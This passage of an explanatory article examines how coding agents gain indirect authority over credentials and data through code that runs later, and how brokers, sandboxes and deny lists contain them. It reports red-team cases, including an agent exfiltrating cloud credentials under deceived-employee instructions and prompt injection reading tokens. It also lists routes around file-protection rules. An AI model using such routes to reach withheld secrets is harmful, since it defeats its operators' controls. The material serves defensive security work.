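# Indirect access: coding agents that write programs for credentials and data they cannot see

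## Permission to use a resource and authority over it

A coding agent is a language model that writes, edits and runs code over many steps with little supervision. Companies have good reason to keep passwords and sensitive data away from it, since it makes mistakes and outsiders may trick it. But the agent writes much of its code for someone else to run. A program it wrote without a password can run the next night with the password, on a machine the agent never accesses. Indirect access is the authority a party gains over a resource by writing code that will run with someone else's permissions.

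Operating-system researchers were already working on this problem in the 1970s, when many customers shared one computer and used each other's programs. Most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### How a code change travels

A language model produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a test, and applies permission rules to them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Every harness has some way to decide which actions to run immediately, which to hold for consent and which to refuse, but the methods differ enormously. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of roughly 100 lines, has only a cost limit and a step limit. Codex combines policy rules, a language model that reviews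 requests for approval, and isolation by the operating system. These rules can also change while the model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update to the harness can alter which tools the agent has.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent's code can reach. It may be a container on a developer's laptop or a machine in the cloud. A sandbox does not necessarily isolate tasks from each other. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that files and processes may persist after one task and create risks for the next.

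A credential, or secret, is a password, key or token that proves to a system that the sender may make a request. The simplest way to keep a credential from an agent is to leave it out of the sandbox. If the agent needs access to the system while it works, a credential broker outside the sandbox can add the credential to the agent's requests.

Once the code is ready, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it can be merged into the project. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats an agent that can change tests or open pull requests as a different risk from one that only reads and summarizes code. After the merge, an automated build pipeline builds, tests and deploys the code, often with its own credentials.

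Suppose a company's finance team wants a report every morning showing total pay by department, taken from the payroll database. A developer gives the task to a coding agent. The agent gets a description of the database tables and a few rows of invented data, but no password. It writes a job to produce the report, tests it on the invented rows and opens a pull request. An engineer reads the change and merges it, and the build pipeline installs the job on a server. At two in the morning, the server starts the job and supplies the real password.

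| Moment | Who acts | What that party may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The coding agent | Edit project files, run tests on invented data, open a pull request | Log in to the payroll database, merge its own change |
| Approving | The reviewing engineer | Merge or reject the change | Often, log in to the payroll database |
| Running | The job, under its own account on the server | Log in to the database, write the report | Change its own code |

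No one in the table breaks a rule. The agent never holds the password and has probably stopped working hours before the job starts. But it wrote the code, so it chose what the job does within the limits set by the password. Its database query determines which tables and columns the job reads. If the job's account may also update or delete records, the code determines whether the job does so. The code also determines where the result goes, which could be the finance team's folder or, if the server's network allows it, an address outside the company. The engineer can refuse any of these choices, but only by noticing them in the proposed code.

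### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes permission from authority, two words that people often use interchangeably. Permissions determine what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a file that lists a Unix system's accounts, and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, she is acting as a proxy, and Bob has authority to read the file.

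Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), changed the example from reading a file to writing to it, and listed three conditions for Bob to do this through Alice. Bob must have permission to talk to Alice, Alice must have permission to write to the file, and Alice must choose to write whatever text Bob asks for. An administrator can check the first two conditions in the system's settings, but the third depends on Alice's behaviour, which no list of permissions records.

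If the coding agent takes Bob's place and the payroll job takes Alice's, the condition about behaviour becomes much easier to meet, because the agent wrote the instructions that the job follows, whereas Bob had to rely on Alice's cooperation. Miller's model also covers this case. In it, a component called a loader creates a running program from code that describes its behaviour and a set of references to the things it can use. In the payroll example, the agent supplies the code and the company supplies the references, including the database login.

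How could the company know beforehand what authority the agent will end up with? Miller compares several ways of calculating it. Looking up Bob's current permissions is trivial, and Miller classes it as unsafe, because it cannot reveal indirect access. Calculating the authority that Bob will eventually have would be safe but is intractable, since the answer depends on what every program along the way will do. That leaves overestimates. One of them uses only the map of who may contact what, and so allows for any behaviour at all by the programs on the path. A tighter one also takes into account how some of those programs behave. With EA for eventual authority, BA for the bound that uses behaviour and TA for the bound that uses only the map (its topology), Miller's result is

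EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

If an access is missing from either bound, Bob will never have it. If it is present, the answer is "maybe".

For the payroll job, a check of current permissions shows that the agent has no access to salaries. This is reassuring but useless, because the map shows a path from the agent through the pull request and the job to the database, so the agent's authority may extend to everything the job's password permits. By that standard, a company could hardly accept code from anyone it would not also trust with the password. A smaller estimate requires looking at behaviour, which here means reading the job's code and establishing that it sums one column and writes one file. Code review and automated checks try to do this, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the code is read. The estimate also omits covert channels, such as a program signalling information through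 the timing of its actions, because Miller's analysis deliberately covers only overt causes.

### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its permissions even when its code isn't bad. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on which language features people used, in a file in SYSX. To let it write that file, staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in the directory, including the billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler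 had the license, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to name files elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate reasons to use it. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but that would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code had been correct until someone granted the license. According to Hardy, the compiler then ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the license, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for each file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more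 than two.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the story to four conditions. Let U be a user, D a deputy, and (o, r) a right r over an object o. A confused deputy occurs when

1. U does not have (o, r),
2. D has (o, r),
3. U sends D a request, and
4. D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

Deceit appears nowhere in the definition. An innocent user who mistyped a file name would satisfy it.

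The payroll job meets most of these conditions. The agent lacks the right to read salaries, the job has it, and the job reads them as a consequence of what the agent did. Condition 3 fits less well, because the agent wrote the job rather than sending it a request. Hardy briefly mentions a problem closer to this case, the "companion problem" of the Trojan horse, in which anyone who runs a program yields authority to it, and the program's author may have had other plans for that authority. At Tymshare the trouble came from a bad request to an ordinary program, whereas the payroll server makes an ordinary request when it starts the nightly job, so any trouble is in the program. The program's author need not be hostile, because a careless query reaches the same records by the same route as a malicious one.

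Sometimes the agent itself is the deputy. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show all salaries from the human-resources database, which the agent may open but the employee may not. Withholding the database from the agent prevents this completely. The agent still has permission to write code, though, and outsiders can try to exploit that permission through prompt injection, text placed where an AI system will read it so that the system follows it as an instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that such requests arrive inside a document, an email or a tool's output, whereas Hardy's compiler received an explicit call, and that the agent's response depends on its prompt and is probabilistic. In the payroll case, a sentence planted in a bug report could influence the query that the agent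 writes, and the engineer would then be reviewing code partly shaped by an unknown outsider.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

The Tymshare compiler could name a file without specifying which of its rights it was relying on, and the system allowed the request if any of those rights permitted it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this ambient authority, which is authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way, and so does the payroll server if it grants database access to the job's account as a whole. All the code in the job, including any outside library that the agent chose to include, can then reach every table that the account can reach.

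Capabilities are the main response to this problem. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named in it. A capability therefore combines the name of an object with the right to use it. The Tymshare compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give, so the compiler would not need a rule about directories.

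Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two everyday Unix programs that can both copy a file. The program cp receives two file names as text and opens the files itself. It therefore needs the power to open any file that the user might name, which amounts to all of the user's authority over the file system. With cat, the user's command shell can open the two files first and pass them along already open, and those two open files are all the authority that cat needs for the task. (On real Unix systems cat runs with the user's full authority anyway. The point is that it could do without.)

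If a payroll job worked like cat, the company would give it one open file for the report and a connection that returns only department totals, rather than a general password. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described similar arrangements, in which a guarding program decides what to release based on the content of the data. In one of their examples, the program gives access to every salary under $15,000 in a file of salaries. In another, which concerns data in general, it releases certain statistical aggregates but no individual entries. They also noted that people may be able to infer individual entries from the statistics. The payroll job has this weakness, because the total for a department with one employee is that employee's salary.

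This narrows the choices open to the code's author, sometimes drastically, but it helps less when the task needs the sensitive data. A job that prints payslips must read individual salaries, and its code then determines what happens to them. Saltzer and Schroeder call the remaining problem confinement, which means giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue, contrary to a common belief at the time, that capability systems can confine programs, because a group of programs with no references to anything outside the group has no way to send information out. A payroll job cannot be isolated that completely because it must deliver its output.

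Researchers have recently applied capabilities to coding agents themselves. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a harness that fixes the maximum authority for a task before the agent reads any project files, so that text the agent finds later cannot enlarge it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a monitor that also revokes permissions. An agent might receive the right to edit a file for one subtask and lose it when the tests for that subtask pass. In a controlled comparison, the monitor rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had closed, while a system with the same grants and no revocation allowed all ten. The tests were small and depended on a correct written contract for each task. The monitor governs only the agent's own tool calls. The payroll job runs hours later under another account and makes no calls through the agent's harness,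 so revoking all the agent's permissions at the end of the afternoon would not change what the job does.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's paper recur throughout the literature on agents. Least privilege requires every program and user to operate with only the privileges the job needs. Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." A company that withholds the payroll password from its coding agent can fairly claim to follow least privilege, and its database probably implements complete mediation.

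Miller and Shapiro observed that nobody could tell whether "least privilege" meant least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. In the payroll example, the agent is close to the ideal of least permission because it has no access to the database, but it may have all of the job's authority. Least authority would require the company to restrict the job's account as well, for instance to read-only access to the few columns that the report uses. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends similarly detailed permissions for AI agents, specifying particular rows and operations. Such permissions seem at least as useful for the programs that agents write.

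Complete mediation has a different gap, because a valid login does not establish who wrote a query. At two in the morning the database checks each query from the job, correctly finds a valid login and answers. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the principle requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, but the database identifies only the job's account. The result may be the kind of failure that *Accountable partial understanding* describes, which the system's permissions formally authorize even though it violates what the organization wanted.

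They were also sceptical of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check to save time, since the facts may have changed. An approved pull request is one such result. The engineer reviews the code once, and the job then runs on that approval every night, perhaps for years, while the database gains new columns and the report folder gains new readers. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* reports the same weakness over a shorter period. The prompts by which harnesses ask users for consent are ineffective if the command or the files change between approval and execution.

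### A test for withholding access

Comparing two arrangements can show which harms are prevented by withholding a credential or a dataset and which are left to other safeguards. The agent, task and reviewer are the same in both, but in the first the agent holds the payroll password while it works, and in the second only the job receives it. Withholding prevents a harm if it can happen in the first arrangement but not in the second. If the harm can happen in both, something else has to stop it, such as the review or a limit on the running job. Withholding may still make that harm rarer or slower, which can be checked by measuring how often or how quickly it happens in each arrangement.

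Saltzer and Schroeder's list of security violations gives three harms to consider: unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and denial of use to people who are entitled to it. They note that an intruder can modify information without seeing it, and a coding agent with no database access could do the same through the job it writes. Password theft also belongs on the list, because even if the password is withheld from the agent, the job the agent wrote receives it every night.

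## Keeping credentials outside the agent's sandbox

The agent in the payroll example never needed the payroll password, but it needed a credential for the company's code host, which accepts pull requests only from recognised accounts. Coding agents usually need a token for the code host and a key for the company that runs the language model, and often others for issue trackers or cloud services. The easiest way to supply these credentials is to copy them into the sandbox as files or environment variables (named values that programs can look up), but then every program the agent writes can read them.

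Many tools still depend on credentials that are easy to copy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. Of these servers, 88% require credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The paper also cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 were valid. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that pasting a key into a chat with an agent even once can leave several lasting copies, because the systems that receive it are designed to retain data.

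### The February 2026 exercise

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a deceived employee passed malicious instructions to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. All the attempts used the same prompt, so the result is not a general failure rate for agents.

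Anthropic's defences in the model check for actions that depart from what the user wants. They found nothing unusual here because the instructions came from the user, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. The company reports much better results on a prompt injection benchmark, where attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. But such defences only make a bad action less likely, and Anthropic concluded that this one had to be stopped in the environment. File boundaries could have kept the credentials out of the agent's reach, and egress controls (rules on where a program may send data) could have blocked the transmission regardless of anyone's intent.

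### One request through a broker

Suppose the payroll agent is ready to open its pull request, which requires a token for the code host. The company runs a credential broker outside the sandbox, and the sandbox can reach the network only through that broker.

1. The agent's code writes an ordinary web request to the code host. In place of the token it puts a meaningless placeholder, or nothing at all.
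2. The broker identifies the session that sent the request and checks whether that session may contact the code host. If not, it refuses.
3. The broker takes the real token from its store and writes it into the request.
4. The broker forwards the request. The code host sees a valid token and opens the pull request, and the response returns through the broker.
5. The broker records the request in a log.

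Anthropic recommends this pattern in its guide to deploying Claude Code securely, and also explains the main practical difficulty, which is encryption. A program normally encrypts its web traffic all the way to the destination, so a broker can't read the request or add a token. The broker can decrypt each request, add the token and encrypt it again, but only if the programs in the sandbox trust the broker's certificate. Alternatively, the agent's code can call a custom tool, and a service outside the sandbox then makes the authenticated request.

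A service's response might also expose the credential, for example by repeating it in an error message. Docker, whose software packages and isolates programs, masks some secrets in responses before they reach the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* warns that the filter cannot recognise every form in which a service might return a secret.

### Four published designs

Anthropic's Managed Agents is a hosted service that runs agents on long tasks. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version ran the code Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials. To obtain the tokens, an attacker needed only a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic decided that narrowing each token's permissions would not be enough alone, because it meant assuming that Claude could do little with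 a limited token, and models keep getting more capable. The company instead moved the tokens to where the generated code could not reach them.

The service keeps credentials away from the agent in two ways. For a code repository, it uses the repository's token when the sandbox starts to copy the code and set up the connection to the original, so the agent can fetch and send changes without handling the token. For other tools, the credentials stay in a vault outside the sandbox. Claude calls the tool through a proxy, which receives a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and contacts the outside service.

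Anthropic also moved the harness out of the container. Ubl and Arora (2026) recommend the same separation in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*. They argue that if the harness shares a sandbox with the code the agent generates, that code can steal the harness's credentials or, if a broker is in place, misuse them through it.

Docker Sandboxes, which runs each agent in a small virtual machine, can supply a placeholder to existing programs that won't start unless they find a key in an environment variable. If a request is going to a domain associated with the key's service, a proxy on the developer's computer overwrites the authentication header with the real key. OpenAI offers placeholders for its hosted agents, and Anthropic has added them to Managed Agents. A placeholder won't work for a program that has to compute something with the key, such as a digital signature. OpenAI advises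 developers to keep such operations outside the sandbox and let the agent call them as tools.

Docker treats SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, differently. The private key stays on the developer's computer, where the agent's code cannot copy it. But by default, any process in the sandbox can use the key to authenticate or sign data through a helper program on that computer, as Docker's *Isolation layers* explains.

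Cloudflare, a company that runs websites and programs on its own network, took a different approach with Code Mode. Varda and Pai observe in *Code Mode* that models perform better when they write a program that uses several tools than when they call the tools one by one, because they have seen enormous amounts of real code in training but only contrived examples of tool calls. Code Mode therefore turns the available tools into a programming interface and has the model write a program that uses it. The program runs in a sandbox with no general network access. It receives objects called bindings, each with a fixed set of functions for a service. When the program calls a function, a supervisor outside the sandbox adds the access token and passes the request to the service.

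A binding is close to a capability in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. Varda and Pai prefer bindings to network filters because the limits are clearer. Whoever writes a filter has to work out which traffic a task needs, and the model has to predict what the filter will block. With a binding, the program may call any function the interface offers.

### CapSeal and its test

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) goes further by restricting the form of each request. Its prototype broker first registers the agent's session. The agent then requests a particular kind of access, and the broker grants it, refuses it or requires extra approval. A successful request gives the agent a handle that works only within the session and expires after a set time. Each time the agent uses the handle, the broker checks that the message is new, so that nobody can record a message and resend it. The broker then performs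 the action and adds an entry to a log designed to reveal tampering.

For web requests, a handle might allow one method (such as reading or submitting data), one host and one path. The broker also limits the size of the request, accepts only certain headers and compares the body with a declared structure. For SSH, the broker runs the remote command itself. The handle fixes the host, the user and a command template, and the broker verifies the remote machine's identity. Jin and colleagues rejected the kind of SSH forwarding that Docker offers because it would still give the agent a powerful channel whose misuse is hard to limit.

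The evaluation compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent the secret directly. Scripts ran three scenarios each for web requests and SSH: a legitimate request, a prompt that tried to make the agent reveal the credential, and a prompt that tried to make it use the credential outside its permitted scope.

| Outcome | Two baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web key revealed | 100% | 0% |
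| SSH key revealed | 0% | 0% |
| Credential used out of scope, web and SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate request completed, web and SSH | 100% | 100% |

The result for web keys is clear but unsurprising, since an agent cannot reveal a key it does not have. The test provides no evidence that CapSeal's more distinctive feature, the restriction on the form of requests, prevents misuse. No out-of-scope request succeeded under any of the systems, so CapSeal could not do better than the baselines. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate of these requests is 0 to 3.7%, which is what 100 trials without a success would give.

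In a separate speed test against servers on the same machine, CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. Delays this small would be negligible next to the time a language model takes to respond, so speed is a weak reason not to check requests in detail.

### What a broker gains

The comparison from the previous section applies to the payroll agent's token for the code host. In one arrangement the token is in the sandbox, and in the other a broker holds it.

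The broker prevents theft of the token if the broker is secure and the sandbox contains no other copy. Jin and colleagues do not consider attackers who control the whole machine, since they could read the broker's memory. Forgotten copies are probably a more common problem. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security architecture for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell settings, configuration files and project folders. Docker can protect a developer's repository by having the agent work on a private copy, but the agent can still read the original from the sandbox, including password files that the developer never meant to share.

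The agent's code also cannot keep the credential for use after the session. If the credential is inside the sandbox, a stolen token works from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it. If the credential stays outside, the code has at most a placeholder or a session token. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork, for example, keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives the virtual machine a more limited token for each session. Revoking that token leaves the user's own credentials valid.

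A broker can restrict a credential more narrowly than the issuing service allows. Docker lets a developer restrict a key to one sandbox, and CapSeal can restrict it to one type of request. This is useful because, as *Agent Authenticator* notes, credentials often grant far more access, for far longer, than the task requires.

Revoking a credential is easier when it is stored in one place, but products differ in how they apply changes to running sessions. When a user changes a key in Anthropic's vault, running sessions use the new one on their next call, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Docker also applies changes to stored service keys without a restart. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes keep the old key until the developer creates a new session. Deleting a stored credential there neither stops a running session nor cancels the token with the service that issued it, so a company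 responding to an incident would have to do both separately.

The last benefit is a log of what the agent's code requested. This may be the only record that distinguishes the agent's actions from those of the employee whose token the broker adds, because both appear under the employee's account on the code host. *Tracekit Box* (2026) criticises the logs that existing sandboxes keep, because the sandbox's operator writes them on the machine that runs it, and proposes signing a record at every exit from the sandbox. Even an authentic log can fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic observes that after a prompt injection succeeds, the log may show only a successful, authorised request.

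### Checking the destination or the operation

A broker still lets the agent's code make any request that the broker accepts. Ubl and Arora write that a broker that adds credentials to network traffic prevents generated code from copying a secret, but the code can still use the secret for unexpected requests while it is running. *Caging the Agents* describes the same limit for an attacker who takes over the agent, who can use the proxy but doesn't get the raw credentials behind it.

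How much that leaves depends on what the broker checks. Suppose the payroll agent's token has full rights over all the company's repositories. One broker checks only that requests go to the code host. Another also reads each request and lets the agent only read the payroll repository, send changes to one branch and open a pull request.

| What the agent's code tries to do | Broker that checks the destination | Broker that checks the operation |
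|---|---|---|
| Send the token to an unknown website | Refuses | Refuses |
| Open a pull request for the payroll job | Accepts | Accepts |
| Merge its own pull request | Accepts | Refuses |
| Delete another team's repository | Accepts | Refuses |
| Send a faulty or malicious payroll job to its branch | Accepts | Accepts |

The code host might refuse some of these requests under its own rules, such as by requiring an engineer's approval before a merge. The broker that checks only the destination adds no protection in those cases. It also creates a form of ambient authority, since any program in the sandbox that contacts the code host can use the token.

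Checks on the destination are common because they are simple and work for any service. In Anthropic's vaults, a user can list the hosts that may receive a credential, but *Credentials*, Anthropic's technical reference, specifies that entries cannot include paths, so the list cannot distinguish between repositories on the same host. A user can also choose an "unrestricted" setting, which lets the credential go to any host the sandbox may contact. Docker's network rules can also be broad. Docker warns that some domains it allows by default cover many services unrelated to AI. After data left through an approved domain, Anthropic came to regard a list of permitted destinations as a "capability grant", because the agent can use every function available at those destinations.

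Anthropic's web version of Claude Code checks the operation for one kind of traffic, requests from Git, the program that manages versions of code. Git logs in to a proxy with a limited credential made for the purpose. The proxy verifies this credential and the content of the request, for example that the agent is sending changes only to the configured branch, before it attaches the real GitHub token (Anthropic, *Beyond permission prompts*, 2025).

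NVIDIA's OpenShell, another sandbox for agents, applies similar rules to web requests more generally. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the default rules let an agent read from GitHub but block an attempt to write a file, and the log records the reason. The developer then allows writing to one repository. For one of GitHub's interfaces, the example rules cover individual actions, so the agent may create an issue but not delete a repository. The developer pastes a GitHub token into the conversation, so the agent has the credential, but the proxy still blocks the write until the developer changes the rules. Hiding a credential and checking an operation are therefore separate protections, and a company can use either alone.

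Operation checks require someone to know each service well enough to write the rules. NVIDIA's tutorial suggests that the developer ask a coding agent on their own machine to draft new rules based on the reason for the refusal, then review the draft before applying it. This is convenient, but it is also a small case of indirect access, because one agent writes the rules for what another may do. A hurried developer may also approve more than the task needs.

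Fixed interfaces avoid some of this work, but they can be very broad too. *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare article by Carey with the same main title, presents a server with two tools, one for searching the company's programming interface and one for running code against it. Together they give an agent access to more than 2,500 operations. The user selects permissions when connecting, and the server narrows the token to match, so the agent's authority depends almost entirely on the user's selection. Ubl and Arora recommend narrower tools. An agent that helps one customer should get a tool that works only on that customer's data, rather than a general tool that takes a customer number, because a prompt injection could change the number.

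The last row of the table is the hardest for any broker. The agent is supposed to send the payroll job to its branch, and the broker's rules describe that request but don't establish what the code will do when it runs. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, address this by pairing a credential vault with a holding area for code. The agent works on a local copy of the repository and never reaches the real one. A person inspects the changes and forwards them if they are acceptable. This lets the agent make many small changes without interruption, but Vyskočil and colleagues concede that the inspection is "certainly not trivial", especially if the agent is trying to hide something. If the person forwards the payroll job, the server will later give it the database password, and the broker will not be involved in that run.

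## Data that the program may read and the agent may not

The payroll agent could work with invented rows because the program it was writing needs the real salaries only when it runs on the server. Other programs need protected material during development. A compiler, which turns source code into a program that a machine can run, must read every source file it compiles, and a coding agent usually runs the compiler itself to check whether its last edit worked. If one of those files must be kept from the agent, the compiler still has to read it in the same sandbox where the agent is working.

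Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes using Claude Code at the University of Iowa to work on a flow solver, a program that calculates how fluids move. The agent edits the solver, builds it, reads the compiler's error messages and corrects its edits. Roy considers this loop the reason to use an agent on research code at all. Such solvers commonly combine an open-source base with a research group's own models of materials and chemical reactions. The models may be unpublished, or the group may hold them under a license that lets it publish results but not share the algorithms. Anything the agent reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine. Roy therefore wanted a simple rule that lets the compiler read the model files but keeps the agent from reading them.

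"Agent" here covers the language model, the harness's file tools, the shell the harness starts, every process started from that shell, and the helper programs the harness runs or contacts, since any of these can pass text to the model. The one exception to the rule is that the output of an ordinary build may reach the agent, even when an error message quotes the line of protected code that the compiler rejected.

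### Why the usual controls cannot express the rule

Four mechanisms restrict the agent's access to the files. The container determines which user account the agent runs under and which folders are available. The compiler runs under the same account in the same container as the agent, so these settings give both access to the same files.

The harness also has permission rules, including a deny list of patterns. Before it runs a tool call, it compares the text of the command or the path with those patterns. Its sandbox, an operating-system boundary around shell commands, restricts access by path, so blocking a protected path would also block the compiler and the build would fail. The sandbox can exempt build commands by name, but the exemption then applies to whatever the agent asks those commands to do.

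The last mechanism is an instruction file, plain-language notes that the agent reads at the start of each session. The file can contain the whole rule, including the purpose for which someone may open a file, but nothing stops the agent from breaking the rule. According to Roy, even a model that isn't hostile might misread the task, produce a faulty command or follow text it found in a file.

The compiler runs as a child process of the agent's own shell, so when it opens a protected file, its read looks identical to the agent's under all four mechanisms. The reads differ in their purpose and in where the file's contents end up, which is compiled code on the same machine for the compiler and the model's context for the agent. None of the three mechanisms that enforce anything can express this difference in a rule.

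Roy writes as an ordinary user, who cannot change the harness or load a security policy into the operating system's kernel. An administrator of the host machine has more options.

### Fifteen routes to a protected file

Roy listed fifteen ways a protected file's contents could reach the agent, and classified each by the mechanisms that would block it. The container and the instruction file would block none of them.

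| Which mechanism covers the route | Routes | What the routes have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | Plain reads that any deny list would name |
| Sandbox only | 7 | Shell commands that open the protected path without matching a forbidden pattern |
| Permission rules only | 1 | The harness's built-in tool for reading files |
| Neither | 5 | Reads by programs that the rules already allow |

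Anthropic designed the permission rules and the sandbox for different operations, so they cover different routes. According to the documentation that Roy cites, the sandbox limits shell commands and the processes they start, while the built-in file tools follow the permission rules. This division leaves five routes on which neither one checks reads, which violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, that every access must be checked.

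Those five routes go through the compiler, the build recipe, the version-control tool and two kinds of helper program that the harness uses. Roy considers the compiler the most important. A compiler can print a source file as well as compile it, and the build cannot work unless the compiler is allowed to open the protected files. The permission that the build needs therefore also gives the agent a way to read those files, much as the Tymshare compiler's license exposed the billing file.

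The evidence for this classification is weak in places. It covers one deployment of one company's product, and Roy alone wrote the rules, chose the routes and judged them. There are 60 judgements, one for each combination of fifteen routes and four mechanisms. Four come directly from the rule set and five restate the company's documentation. Another 21 are Roy's reasoning from that documentation or from the way shells behave. The remaining 30 follow automatically, because the container treats all the protected files alike and the instruction file enforces nothing. In July 2026 Roy saw the harness refuse two of the routes in a trial on decoy files, and did not run the other thirteen. Testing a route on the real files would have disclosed them if the route worked, and otherwise would have given evidence about only one way of writing one command.

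So the count of five is not a leak rate, and a new release of the harness could change it. The explanation is less likely to change. Matching the text of a command does not control which files get opened, and a rule about a path cannot specify which program may read it. Roy quotes warnings about similar gaps from other companies' documentation. GitHub says its feature for excluding files from Copilot does not work in Copilot's command-line tool or agent mode, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, says its ignore file cannot block the agent's terminal.

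### A deny list over five weeks

Roy also recorded how one deny list changed while the directory and single file it protected stayed the same. The list started with 14 rules naming 10 commands.

| Revision | Rules | New command names | Total command names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 488 | 118 | 128 |
| 2 | 540 | 13 | 141 |
| 3 | 556 | 4 | 145 |
| 4 | 586 | 0 | 145 |

The fourth revision suggests that the list is not close to complete, even though the number of new names has been falling. Fifteen commands already on the list had been blocked for the directory but not for the single file, because the script that generated the rules kept a separate list of commands for each target and nothing compared the two. Roy has since generated all the rules from a single inventory, which fixes that mistake. But a deny list still permits whatever its author left out, and nobody can check 586 rules by reading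 them.

The list also gets in the way of ordinary work. Over seven weeks the harness refused 64 commands, 54 of which were chains of several commands that it refused whole because of one objectionable part. Only four of the 64 refusals were classed under protected files, and none blocked ordinary work on those files. Most refusals came from rules that kept the agent within certain locations or stopped it from deleting things. Roy warns against deriving a rate from these counts, which come from one project and omit refusals by the built-in file tools.

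### Deciding by purpose

The kind of rule that Roy wanted is called purpose-based access control in the security literature. It permits or refuses an access according to what the access is for. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, developed it for companies that make promises to customers, such as to use their addresses for shipping but not for marketing.

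In their design, purposes form a tree, with general purposes above more specific ones. Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. Let AIP\* be the allowed purposes together with everything below them in the tree, and PIP\* the prohibited purposes together with everything above and below them. The database grants an access with purpose AP if

AP ∈ AIP\* and AP ∉ PIP\*.

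A computer can easily make this check once it has the true purpose. Byun and colleagues consider three ways to get it. The system can ask the user, which requires complete trust in the user. It can register each application with a fixed purpose, which fails for complex applications that may use various data for several purposes. Or it can infer the purpose from the context. If an employee in the shipping department opens a customer's address during business hours with a particular application, the purpose is probably shipping. Roy reports that by 2008 Byun and Li judged such inference hard to do accurately.

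For the flow solver, the instruction file amounts to asking the agent, and exempting the build from the deny list to registering an application. These measures don't slow the edit-build-fix loop, but they don't reliably keep the files from the agent either. A build can serve many purposes, including printing the files it reads. Inference is no more reliable with the information available, because the harness can use only the command, which the agent writes.

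*AgentBouncer* (2026), a recent defence, bases the inference on more information. It has a language model judge individual file accesses rather than whole commands. Given the agent's task and current tool call, the model decides whether each access is necessary for the task and whether it could do harm. It is instructed to refuse access to keys and credential files unless the task explicitly requires them, and to allow harmless accesses whose necessity is unclear. On the flow solver, such a judge could in principle tell an ordinary build from a command that prints a protected file. It could also be wrong, and approving the compiler's read does not limit what the compiler's error messages then quote.

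### Deciding by program

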